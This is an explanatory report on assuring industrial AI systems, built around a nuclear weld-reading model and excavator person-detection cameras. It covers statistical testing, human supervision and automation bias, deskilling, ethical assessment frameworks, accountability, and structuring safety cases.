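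The statement is too strong if read literally. Testing a static component on a random sample can set a limit on its failure rate, even if nobody understands how it works. The regulators also argue that complex systems have so many internal states that testing alone cannot give significant assurance. That is a good objection to tests designed to cover every state, but statistical tests are not designed to do that. A test on twenty-nine random defects supports the same claim about a model whether it has a thousand weights or a billion.

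The statement is easier to defend as a warning about what a test leaves out. The limit applies to a particular population of films, and the regulators note that performance in a laboratory may not carry over to a plant, and that many AI systems change over time, which makes earlier results obsolete. If the site receives a new type of weld, the failure rate could be far above the tested limit, and no formula gives the probability of that. Nuclear protection systems also need much lower failure rates than a feasible test of a model can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the reactor design proposed for Britain in 2011 required its protection system to fail no more than once in a billion demands.

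*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, yet recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing can set an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but finds that in practice this bound is too high for systems such as avionics.

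Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that estimates of software reliability matter for showing that risks are ALARP. A dutyholder that has no idea how often a model misses cracks cannot judge whether an additional ultrasonic inspection is worth its price. Ashmore expects such estimates to be practical in some cases but not all. He also warns that a company that merely follows a standard may overlook chances to reduce risk.

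The joint principles are not binding, so a dutyholder may still present a statistical result alongside the protection that the rest of the system provides. ONR has since acknowledged that there may be no recognised consensus on how to assure AI. It suggests extra protective measures during commissioning and early operation, while the dutyholder learns about the risks.

A defensible claim about the weld reader would state the model version, the operating domain, how the assessor chose the defects, and how many the model found and missed. Those results might support 90% detection with 95% confidence. If the model misses one crack in ten and the plant needs fewer than one in a thousand to get through, ultrasound, pressure tests and other checks must together catch more than 99% of the cracks the model misses, and the dutyholder needs evidence that they do.

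## Giving people a workable role in supervision

A radiographer is one of the checks that might catch a crack the model misses. The dutyholder can rely on this check only if it knows how often the radiographer would notice the model's mistakes and act on them. That depends on the radiographer, but also on how the dutyholder designs the job.

### What a supervisor needs

Supervisors need enough information to judge the model's answer. When a model reads X-ray films of pipe welds, the supervising radiographer needs the original film at full quality, the type of pipe it shows, and the model's test results on that type of pipe. The radiographer can't check the model's answer if the screen shows only the word "cleared".

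They also need time. A radiographer who must approve 300 films in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, about a third of the five minutes a reading takes in the earlier examples.

Adelard argues that operators must have the skill to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools, and must know how the AI might fail. Operators may suspect a problem they cannot prove, so they also need logs and past results to investigate it, and someone to report it to.

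Authority means that a supervisor can reject the model's result, order another inspection or stop the system without first persuading a manager. Paperwork can undermine that authority, for example if a radiographer has to write a report to disagree with the model but can agree with one click. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort.

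Supervisors also need a reason to stay alert. This is the hardest thing to provide, because someone checking a good model may work for days without finding a mistake.

### Four forms of supervision

| Form | Radiographer's task | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding every case | Read every film, with the model's verdict as a second opinion | The verdict influences the reading, and the company saves little time |
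| Approving recommendations | Confirm or reject each defect the model reports | Approval becomes a habit, and nobody looks at the films the model cleared |
| Reviewing samples | Read a small share of the cleared films | Most missed defects are outside the sample |
| Intervening on alarm | Read only the films that an automatic monitor rejects | A wrong answer that triggers no alarm gets through |

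People often describe these arrangements in terms of a "loop". In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and handles exceptions, and a person over the loop sets goals and reviews overall performance. Adelard considers a person in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses. It suggests that the AI should act only when someone asks it to if the use is more critical or the system is new.

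Having a person approve a model's recommendations can lower the detection rate. In the earlier invented example, the model flags 670 films, 180 with an actionable defect and 490 false alarms. A radiographer who reviews only these films can prevent hundreds of needless repairs but cannot find the 20 defects the model missed. If the radiographer also wrongly dismisses 10% of the real defects, another 18 stay in the plant. Together they find 162 of the 200 defects, or 81%, compared with 90% for the model alone. The dutyholder therefore has to test the two together against the 90% target. It could also require an ultrasonic inspection before anyone dismisses a reported crack.

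Intervening on alarm works only if the operator has time to understand the situation. If an alarm sounds when the waste vehicle from the earlier example is 4.2 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second, the operator has about half a second to react before the vehicle can no longer stop in time. Only an automatic brake can realistically prevent that collision, but a person can still decide whether the vehicle may move again.

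### What a sample of cleared films can show

The weld reader in the same example clears 9,330 films, including the 20 with missed defects. Suppose a radiographer reads a random 5% of them, or about 467 films, which takes 39 hours. A radiographer who spots every defect in the sample would find one of the 20 on average, and would have a 36% chance (0.95^20) of finding none. To have a 95% chance of catching all 20, the same radiographer would need to read 99.7% of the cleared films.

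A sample is better for estimating how many defects the model misses, although a single project gives only a rough estimate. If the radiographer finds one missed defect in 467 films, the 95% confidence interval for missed defects across the whole project runs from one to about 110. If the radiographer finds none, there could still be as many as 58. With 58 missed, the system would have found only 180 of 238 defects, or 76%, so a clean sample does not confirm that it meets the 90% target.

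The estimate improves as results accumulate. Suppose the company uses the same model on ten similar projects, the model finds 1,800 defects in total, and the samples contain ten misses. The detection rate is then probably between 83% and 95%. The company can combine the results only if the model, the films and the mix of defects have stayed much the same.

A miss in the sample can also help the company find others. If the radiographer finds a missed crack in a thick-walled pipe, the company can have someone reread all the cleared films of similar pipes.

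The company can find more defects in the same time by choosing cleared films that scored closer to the reporting threshold. In the earlier threshold example, 1,484 cleared films score between 0.2 and 0.5, and they contain 14 of the 20 missed defects. A radiographer who reads 467 of these films would see about four missed defects on average, compared with one in a random sample of the same size. The other six missed defects are in films that score below 0.2, so the company still needs a random sample to estimate the overall miss rate.

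### Why people miss rare defects

Radiographers miss some defects, and they are likely to miss more when defects are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained a target and 30% when only 1% did.

The weld reader creates the same problem for the person who checks its work. About 27% of the films it reports show an actionable defect, but only 0.2% of the films it clears do. If a radiographer rechecks 5% of the cleared films and misses 30% of the defects in that sample, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 defects falls from 64% to 51%.

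*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. According to its account of earlier work, radiologists and airport security officers miss rare targets much as novices do, mainly because people demand stronger evidence before reporting a target they rarely see. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes these misses to lapses of attention instead. The remedy may depend on which explanation is right, since a rest break might restore attention but would not make defects seem more common.

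The effect may be weaker in a weld shop than in some laboratories because radiographers seldom learn whether a weld they cleared was sound. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they were right. Most of the laboratory tasks also differ greatly from reading welds, so a dutyholder should measure the effect with its own radiographers and films.

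### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias can lead a radiographer to miss a defect that would have been obvious without the model. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct grades from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

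These figures probably exaggerate the effect in ordinary work. The AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than a product in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Still, the experiment shows that experience only partly protects against the effect.

Sánchez also reviews an experiment that is closer to the weld case because the AI failed to mark some cancers. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. If radiographers behaved the same way, one who read every film would find about 8 of the 20 defects the weld reader missed, instead of 14. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

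Evidence on automation bias from other fields is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their real jobs. Qualified radiographers who answer for their decisions may therefore be less likely to accept a wrong AI verdict than many experiments suggest.

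A dutyholder can test whether inspectors catch an AI's errors before relying on them to do so. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that a weld shop could copy. Nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI product, at least four weeks apart, and the AI gave a false alarm on half the scans. For welds, the test should also include defects that the model missed, since missed defects are more dangerous than false alarms.

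### Whether people lose the skill

A radiographer who relies on the model for years may become worse at reading films without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which endoscopists use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that began using AI on some days in late 2021. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction.

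Before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

But the researchers did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without exposure to AI, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The endoscopists may have been more hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The patients may also have differed in ways the statistical adjustments did not cover. The largest falls were at the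 centres with the highest initial detection rates, which could partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period.

The detection rate with AI, 25.3%, was also below the original 28.4%. That difference could be due to chance, but it is also consistent with either a general cause, such as workload, or a loss of skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, questioned whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead.

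Later evidence is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after it was removed. Less experienced endoscopists improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the improvement did not last.

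The two studies may both be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unassisted work while the endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI had been removed. People may pay less attention while they are used to having help, then recover. The Norwegian study has limits too, since the endoscopists gained experience during it and some of the less experienced ones did few examinations in the last phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* summarises a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline over three years, but the study covered only one centre, and developers of the AI were among its authors.

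At a nuclear site, even a temporary decline matters if radiographers have to take over when the model is unavailable. A further risk is that new radiographers trained alongside the model never learn to read difficult films unaided. None of these studies followed beginners who had never worked without AI.

### Design remedies

ONR recommends showing people how uncertain the AI is so that they trust it neither too much nor too little. A display such as "93% confident" could mislead them, because a model's confidence value is not a probability. A measured result is more useful, such as "in tests on pipes this thick, the model missed 3 defects in 10".

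The system can also withhold its answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding answers reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but increased false negatives. That is a bad tradeoff for the weld reader, because a missed crack is worse than a false alarm. If the model gives no verdict, the software should require a full reading and not present the film as probably sound.

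**Seeded test cases.** Airports in many countries insert false images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, then tell the screener that the image was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of this method with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. For 50 students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and gave feedback on these. Another 52 students saw their 50 extra displays, also with feedback, in a single block in which half contained a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

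Further experiments suggested that the method works because it makes targets seem more common, and that it helps people find only targets that resemble the seeded ones. Films with obvious pores would therefore do little to help a radiographer find tight cracks. The company should seed real cracks and unfused areas, preferably ones the model missed in tests. Adding 50 such films to the sample of 467 would raise the share with defects from 0.2% to about 10% and take about four more hours. The company would also learn how many defects the radiographer misses. The software has to keep seeded films out of the inspection records, or a repair crew might cut out a sound weld.

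Becker and colleagues also list measures that did not remove the effect in earlier experiments, such as making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they have not looked at. The evidence on having two people search is inconclusive.

If a radiographer records a verdict before seeing the AI model's, the model cannot influence that first reading. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested this order with people reading medical X-rays. After they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong (9.6 among students). Some people therefore gave up correct answers they had worked out themselves.

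The company can guard against this by keeping the radiographer's first verdict and sending disagreements to a second radiographer, who should not know which verdict came from the model. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the person's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. The company can then count how often the model led a radiographer to change a right answer to a wrong one. An independent reading of every film would remove most of the saving, so the company might reserve it for pipes that will carry radioactive water.

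**Practice without the AI.** There is little evidence that regular unaided work preserves skill. The Polish endoscopists did nearly half of their examinations without AI after its introduction, but their unaided detection rate still fell. Practice may need feedback to be effective. A weld shop could test each radiographer every month on films with known defects, without the model, and compare the scores over time. This would at least reveal a decline in skill before the radiographers had to take over.

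ONR wants operators to be trained to interpret the AI's outputs, recognise problems and judge when it may be unreliable. General teaching about AI is unlikely to be enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of such teaching. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those who received advice without them. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. For the weld reader, the most useful training would probably be for radiographers to read a collection of cases the model actually got wrong, before being told the correct answers.

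### When it is safer to remove the person

Adding a person to a good system can make it worse, so a dutyholder cannot assume that a person and a model together will do better than the model alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have long surpassed, and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little from the model, and written cases leave out much of a doctor's work.

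Some medical systems already work without a specialist's check. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, one such system detected 87.2% of cases of an eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without it. Its task was narrow, and the researchers measured both kinds of error. The weld reader's task is narrow too, but its tests have not yet covered sound welds.

A company can also reduce human work without removing people. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two people read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support, in which clinicians still made the final decisions. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and its readers had 44% less work. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group.

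Removing the human supervisor is easiest to justify when they have no time to act, as with the waste vehicle, or when supervising exposes someone to radiation. It may also be justified when tests show that people's corrections do more harm than good. To test this, the dutyholder can compare the model alone, the radiographer alone and the two together on the same films, counting missed cracks separately from false alarms. In the example where approval lowers detection to 81%, fewer cracks would remain in the plant if the radiographer could not dismiss reported cracks, but more sound welds would be sent for repair. An ultrasonic inspection of each reported crack could prevent many of those repairs.

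People also notice problems that no test covered, such as a film from a different weld. A dutyholder that removes the radiographer needs another way to catch these errors.

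## Meeting ethical duties to workers and the public

When a dutyholder decides how people will supervise an AI system, it also decides whose jobs will change and who will bear the consequences of the system's mistakes. A system can make a site safer overall while leaving most of the remaining risk with one trade or filming everyone who works near it. Ethical reviewers therefore ask who gains, who bears the risk, and whether the system works equally well for everyone. They also ask whether people can understand and contest its decisions, and who is accountable for the results.

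Construction companies already use AI to detect people near heavy machines. The British contractor Balfour Beatty's *Human Form Recognition Camera Specification* (2026) requires cameras on most large excavators, dumpers and loaders. When the software recognises a human shape, it alerts the operator, and a spoken alarm tells the person to move away. This system only warns people, but suppose another contractor has the software stop an excavator whenever someone comes within 2 metres.

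### The PRAISE argument pattern

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) adapts the safety case to ethical questions. Its pattern, PRAISE, is a template for arguing that a particular use of AI is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. People may still object, but the dutyholder must have a good answer to every reasonable objection.

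The team starts by listing the benefits for each group (the principle of beneficence), then the remaining risks of harm (non-maleficence), then any limits on people's ability to act on their own reasons (respect for autonomy). A shortened version for the excavator might look like this.

| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers on foot | Fewer collisions | Missed detections, unfair discipline | Constant filming with no real way to opt out |
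| Excavator operators | Less chance of injuring a colleague | Blame for the system's mistakes | The machine can stop against their wishes |
| Signallers, who guide the machines | Less time beside moving machinery | Loss of work | Little say over changes to their job |
| Contractor | Fewer accidents and delays | Cost of false stops | None |
| Neighbours | Less danger at the site boundary | Noise from spoken alarms | None |

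The principle of justice takes priority, and the team applies it by reading across the table. No group may bear only risk, and any group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must be compensated. Nobody who bears risk may have their autonomy unduly limited. If signallers would lose their jobs, the contractor has to offer them compensation, such as training to operate the machines. Porter and colleagues assume that a system should not be deployed if the team cannot remove these problems. The team also checks whether the system would deepen existing inequalities, for example because agency workers get less training on the alarms than permanent staff.

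The team and the affected groups then discuss the remaining trade-offs. They compare their intuitions about particular cases with ethical principles and with technical and financial facts, and adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium. Balfour Beatty, for instance, lets supervisors switch off the external alarm at night near housing. This lets the neighbours sleep, but workers lose a warning when it is dark. The group might agree that neighbours deserve quiet but that workers should not be put at greater risk to provide it, and settle on a flashing light instead.

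This discussion could easily favour whoever has the most power. Porter and colleagues considered asking participants to imagine not knowing their own place in society, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, but doubted that people could do it. They prefer that everyone commit to finding an outcome that others with the same aim could not reject, with an independent person such as an ethicist present. But on a building site, the contractor employs or pays most of the people in the room, and the independent person can record a worker's objection but cannot make the contractor act on it.

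### Unequal detection

A person-detection system may miss some people more often than others. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested automatic braking in three 2023 car models with a dummy that crossed the road in different clothes. According to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda in 88%. Neither slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, similar to those on road workers' clothing. A Subaru avoided the dummy in every run but one, so the problem is not inherent in the technology.

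The machines tested were cars, and the strips were on black clothing instead of the usual orange or yellow. But the result shows that clothing an employer requires for safety can prevent a machine from detecting a worker.

Other research tests whether detectors miss some groups of people more often than others. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found a miss rate 20% higher for children than for adults. Average rates were similar for men and women, and for people with lighter and darker skin. But earlier work cited in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that detectors missed people with darker skin more often, so a dutyholder cannot assume that its product detects everyone equally well. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* also examines detection of people who are partly hidden or in different postures, which matters on a site where people kneel in trenches.

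As with pores and cracks, an overall detection rate can hide such differences. Suppose workers approach the excavator 1,000 times, 900 times upright and 100 times kneeling. The system misses 1% of the upright approaches and 20% of the kneeling ones. It detects 97.1% of approaches overall, but 20 of its 29 misses involve people who were kneeling. If most of those people are pipelayers, their trade bears most of the remaining risk.

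The contractor should set a minimum detection rate for each condition. If it only required equal rates, a supplier could comply by making the system worse at detecting upright workers. Four kinds of clothing, three postures and two light levels make 24 combinations. Showing 95% detection with 95% confidence takes 59 trials without a miss for each combination, or 1,416 in total. That is feasible with a dummy. As with welds, however, a larger test that allows some misses would reject fewer good systems.

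The Construction Plant-hire Association's draft *Good Practice Guidance for Use of Machine-mounted Human Form Recognition Systems* (2025) says suppliers should be able to show how they have minimised errors, including those from biased training data. It treats detection as an aid and puts physical separation of people and machines first, such as by barriers, which protect workers whether they are standing or kneeling.

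A laser scanner may also help. It records points in space, so it should reveal less about who someone is than a camera does. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) tests detection with a scanner above an indoor workspace and measures how performance changes with distance. The contractor would still have to test the scanner with reflective clothing.

### Surveillance and the right to contest

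Cameras that protect workers also collect evidence about them. Whenever someone enters a working machine's detection zone, Balfour Beatty's specification requires the system to upload a still image that highlights the person. For medium- and high-risk events, it must also upload video from five seconds before the event to five seconds after. Software will sort the clips by risk and look for trends in behaviour, and authorised users will download footage to help train a generative AI model. Balfour Beatty recognises that the video is personal data and says each company that uses the technology must assess its effect on privacy.

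Each of these uses needs its own justification. After a collision, a clip can show that the alarm never sounded, which protects the worker and the operator from unfair blame. Using the same clip to rank workers is harder to defend. It could also make the site less safe, because people who expect punishment may stop reporting near misses. A contractor can reduce this risk by keeping accident investigation separate from staff appraisal and blurring faces in footage used for training or for studying trends.

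Workers also need a way to correct the system's records. In one of Balfour Beatty's examples, a detection on the rear camera while the machine is reversing counts as a high-risk incursion. If a dumper reverses towards someone who is standing still, the system may record that person as the intruder. The worker should be able to see the clip and the reason for its rating, and ask someone with authority to change the rating. A clear account of where the zones are and what the system records would be more useful than an explanation of the neural network.

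Consent alone cannot solve these problems. PRAISE calls for informed consent or, where that is impractical, approval by a trusted regulator on people's behalf. A worker who would lose their job by refusing has not freely agreed, so limits negotiated with workers' representatives give better protection. Pilots have similar concerns. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint paper by the pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA, puts the data rights of aviation professionals first among three urgent issues.

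### Job changes and the Aletheia Framework

Rolls-Royce, whose submarine business is one of the companies behind the weld reader, developed an ethical checklist when it was considering job losses from automation. Lee Glazier, who led the work, says in UNSW BusinessThink's *Rolls-Royce's Aletheia Framework* that unions and works councils took part. The freely available checklist, *The Aletheia Framework 2.0* (2021), has 32 points in three areas. A project team has to give evidence for each point or, according to Rolls-Royce's *Aletheia Framework FAQ*, explain why it does not apply.

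The evidence in the last column is a suggestion for the weld reader.

| Area | Points | Sample requirements | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social impact | 9 | Analyse job changes early with employees or their representatives; explore retraining | Records of meetings with radiographers and the changes that resulted; a funded training plan |
| Accuracy and trust | 12 | Compare the AI with a person; check the training data for bias; have an independent method check some outputs | Detection rates for the models and the radiographers on the same films |
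| Governance | 11 | Name a business owner accountable for outcomes; agree the purpose of any personal data | The name of the manager who will answer for missed defects; limits on the use of radiographers' scores |

Some of the measures that make supervision safer also monitor staff. For example, seeded test films show how well each radiographer performs, so radiographers may reasonably want a guarantee that the company will use their results for training and not to choose whom to dismiss.

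Some points require continuing checks, such as those Rolls-Royce runs on software that analyses data from aircraft engines. TechInformed reports that one test processes data from half a million flights every 12 minutes and compares the result with a known answer to ten decimal places. A match is strong evidence that the software still works as it did before, but not that its answers about a new kind of engine fault are right.

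Aletheia is less demanding than PRAISE about who must benefit from a project. A team can show either that the project improves the well-being of employees or the public, or that it makes the company more competitive. A system that benefited only shareholders could therefore meet this requirement, whereas PRAISE would also require some benefit to the workers who bore its risks. Rolls-Royce also decides which projects to assess. Glazier puts the share of projects with a possible ethical impact at about 0.1%, so the screening questions matter as much as the 32 points.

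### What aviation professionals accept

EASA asked aviation professionals to rate their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7 for eight hypothetical uses of AI, such as monitoring a pilot's body for signs of overload. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports answers from 231 people whose work involved AI or was affected by it. The survey ran for three weeks and closed in January 2024.

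Respondents' ratings averaged 4.4, slightly above the midpoint, with comfort at 4.58, acceptance at 4.34 and trust at 4.28. The lowest-rated case was an AI that replaced air traffic controllers' work and put their skills at risk, with a comfort score of 3.62. Monitoring pilots' bodies was second lowest, at 4.18 overall. Respondents were happiest with an AI that assigned airlines to airport terminals, at 4.88. They were more worried about systems that judged or replaced people than about one that might treat airlines unfairly.

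Waller's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* reports that 171 of 231 respondents (74%) rejected at least one of eight cases. If people judged each case independently, a rejection rate of about 16% per case would produce the same result, so the figure does not mean that three-quarters of respondents opposed AI in aviation. Support for regulation was much clearer. In the six cases for which the paper gives figures, it ranged from 80.5% for terminals to 98.3% for AI that works in a team with people.

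Respondents to EASA's survey may not represent the wider workforce, because EASA recruited them through its own AI community and online, about 81% were men, and most had more than ten years' experience. A survey also cannot show whether an objection is reasonable, which is the test in PRAISE, but it is useful for finding objections. About 28% of the reasons people gave for rejecting a case concerned effects on humans, such as threats to their profession, and 11% concerned data. A safety analysis might have missed many of these objections.

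### Who should answer for an accident

The respondents assigned 39% of the accountability to the organisation that deploys an AI system and only 6% to the person who uses it. After an accident, however, the user may get more of the blame than the organisation. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues call an operator who takes this blame a "liability sink", as Adelard does. The operator may not understand the AI's output well enough to spot a mistake, yet investigators can criticise them for following bad advice or for ignoring good advice.

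Some philosophers see an advantage in leaving nobody responsible for an AI's behaviour, because no individual is then blamed unfairly. Ryan and colleagues reply that the organisation would then fail to learn from its mistakes. They instead distinguish four senses of responsibility, which could apply when, for example, an excavator hits a kneeling worker whom its camera missed.

| Sense | Question | Possible answer |
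|---|---|---|
| Role | Whose task was it to prevent this? | The site manager had to keep people away from the machine |
| Causal | What contributed to it? | The model missed the worker, the supplier had few training images of kneeling people, and the manager had removed a barrier |
| Legal | Who must pay compensation or face a penalty? | This depends on the law and the contracts |
| Moral | Who should explain their conduct? | The supplier, the manager and the operator |

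An AI can be a cause of an accident, but only people and organisations can explain their conduct. Having to explain it does not mean they are at fault. An operator may be blameless, for example, if the screen was clear, the alarm was silent and the worker was in a blind spot.

Ryan and colleagues propose that a safety case use diagrams to link each person, organisation or AI to a decision, action or omission, and to show in what sense it is responsible. Drawing one before deployment can expose a liability sink. For example, if the contractor expects the operator to notice anyone the camera misses, the diagram should show how the operator would see that person. If the operator has no way to do so, the contractor has assigned a duty that the operator cannot perform.

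The same check applies to workers on foot. Balfour Beatty makes pedestrians responsible for staying out of a machine's danger zone until the operator or signaller confirms it is safe. This rule is reasonable if workers know where the zone is and can do their jobs outside it. If the day's schedule requires a pipelayer to work beside a moving excavator, whoever wrote the schedule is more accountable for the danger than the pipelayer.

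### Can ethical claims have evidence?

A sceptic can argue that ethical claims do not belong beside safety claims. Engineers can count collisions, but they have no standard measure of dignity, and two honest assessors may disagree about whether a risk is fairly shared. Porter and colleagues discuss a critic, Munn, who calls ethical principles meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. They also concede that they have no settled way to measure psychological harm, lost autonomy or how much information is enough. Their only example is a hypothetical robotaxi service.

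Much of an ethical argument nevertheless rests on facts that an assessor can check. The contractor can measure detection rates for kneeling workers, count how many disputed incursions a manager corrected, and compare the plan before and after consultation. Safety claims also contain value judgements. For example, a British dutyholder may decide that a precaution is worth buying even though it costs three times its benefit, and it chooses that ratio by judgement rather than experiment.

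The sceptic is still right that tests cannot settle the final step. They can show that pipelayers face twice the risk of other workers, but not whether higher pay makes that fair. The dutyholder should present any conclusion about fairness as a judgement, and record who made it and which objections they rejected. Otherwise an ethics case can become a paperwork exercise, as the Nimrod's safety case did. Porter and colleagues suggest two useful signs that the work is genuine: it finds problems that other methods missed, and it leads to specific changes.

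### The cost of not deploying

Refusing to use a system can also harm people. Moving vehicles are the second most common cause of workplace deaths in Britain, after falls from height, according to the Construction Plant-hire Association. IIHS found in earlier research that automatic braking for pedestrians cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, although it makes little difference on dark roads. If a regulator had banned these systems until they worked equally well at night, it would have allowed many daytime crashes that the systems could have prevented.

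Whether unequal performance justifies a delay depends on what else the system changes. Suppose a group of contractors has 100 collisions a year, 80 with upright workers and 20 with kneeling ones. A camera system would prevent 40 of the collisions with upright workers and 2 of those with kneeling workers. The benefit is unequal, but both groups would be safer, and waiting a year for a better model would mean 42 more collisions. The contractors should install the system and keep working to narrow the gap.

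Now suppose the contractors also remove barriers because they trust the cameras, and collisions with kneeling workers rise from 20 to 35. Total collisions still fall from 100 to 75, so the change is better if only total harm counts. But kneeling workers now face more danger so that others can face less, and they could reasonably reject that. The contractors can avoid this trade-off by keeping the barriers wherever people kneel.

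Glazier makes a stronger argument for some industrial inspections. If AI can do them at least as well as a person, he thinks companies have almost an ethical obligation to stop making people do them in dark rooms or other harsh conditions. He adds that companies must look after workers whose jobs change. This argument depends on evidence that the AI is as good as a person. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's rule that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

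That evidence is incomplete for the weld reader without tests on sound welds. PRAISE would also require a remedy, such as an ultrasonic check before each repair, for crews who would bear the risk of false alarms without any benefit. The companies have a duty to run these tests promptly, since a model that found cracks radiographers miss would make the plant safer for everyone near it.

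## Writing and challenging the safety case

Without tests on sound welds, the companies cannot complete the weld reader's safety case either. A safety case has to connect what the dutyholder has learned about a system, including the results of the hazard analysis and the trials with radiographers, to a conclusion that someone else can check. The safety case for an air traffic control system, for example, may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, so its writers need a way to show how the pieces fit together.

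### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the weld reader finds at least 90% of actionable defects". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a record that the reader found all 29 defects in a test. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it includes the rule that 29 successes out of 29 support a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, and the reasons for believing that the test films resemble the site's.

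Authors sometimes leave out the argument connecting the evidence to a claim because the connection seems obvious to them, but then nobody can challenge the reasoning. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between.

Many industries draw their safety arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which standardizes the diagram but doesn't ensure that the argument is good. A rectangle contains a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram contains a strategy, which explains how a goal is divided into smaller ones. A circle, called a solution, points to evidence. Rounded boxes give the context in which a goal should hold, ovals contain assumptions, and a diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished.

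### An argument for the weld reader

The following fragment is invented, apart from the gap in its last row, which comes from ONR's account of the existing tests.

| GSN element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Using the weld reader for the first reading of new pipe welds is acceptably safe |
| Context C1 | Version 3 of both models, with a fixed threshold and one model of scanner |
| Context C2 | Butt welds in one grade of stainless steel, 10 to 40 millimetres thick, on films that pass the contrast test |
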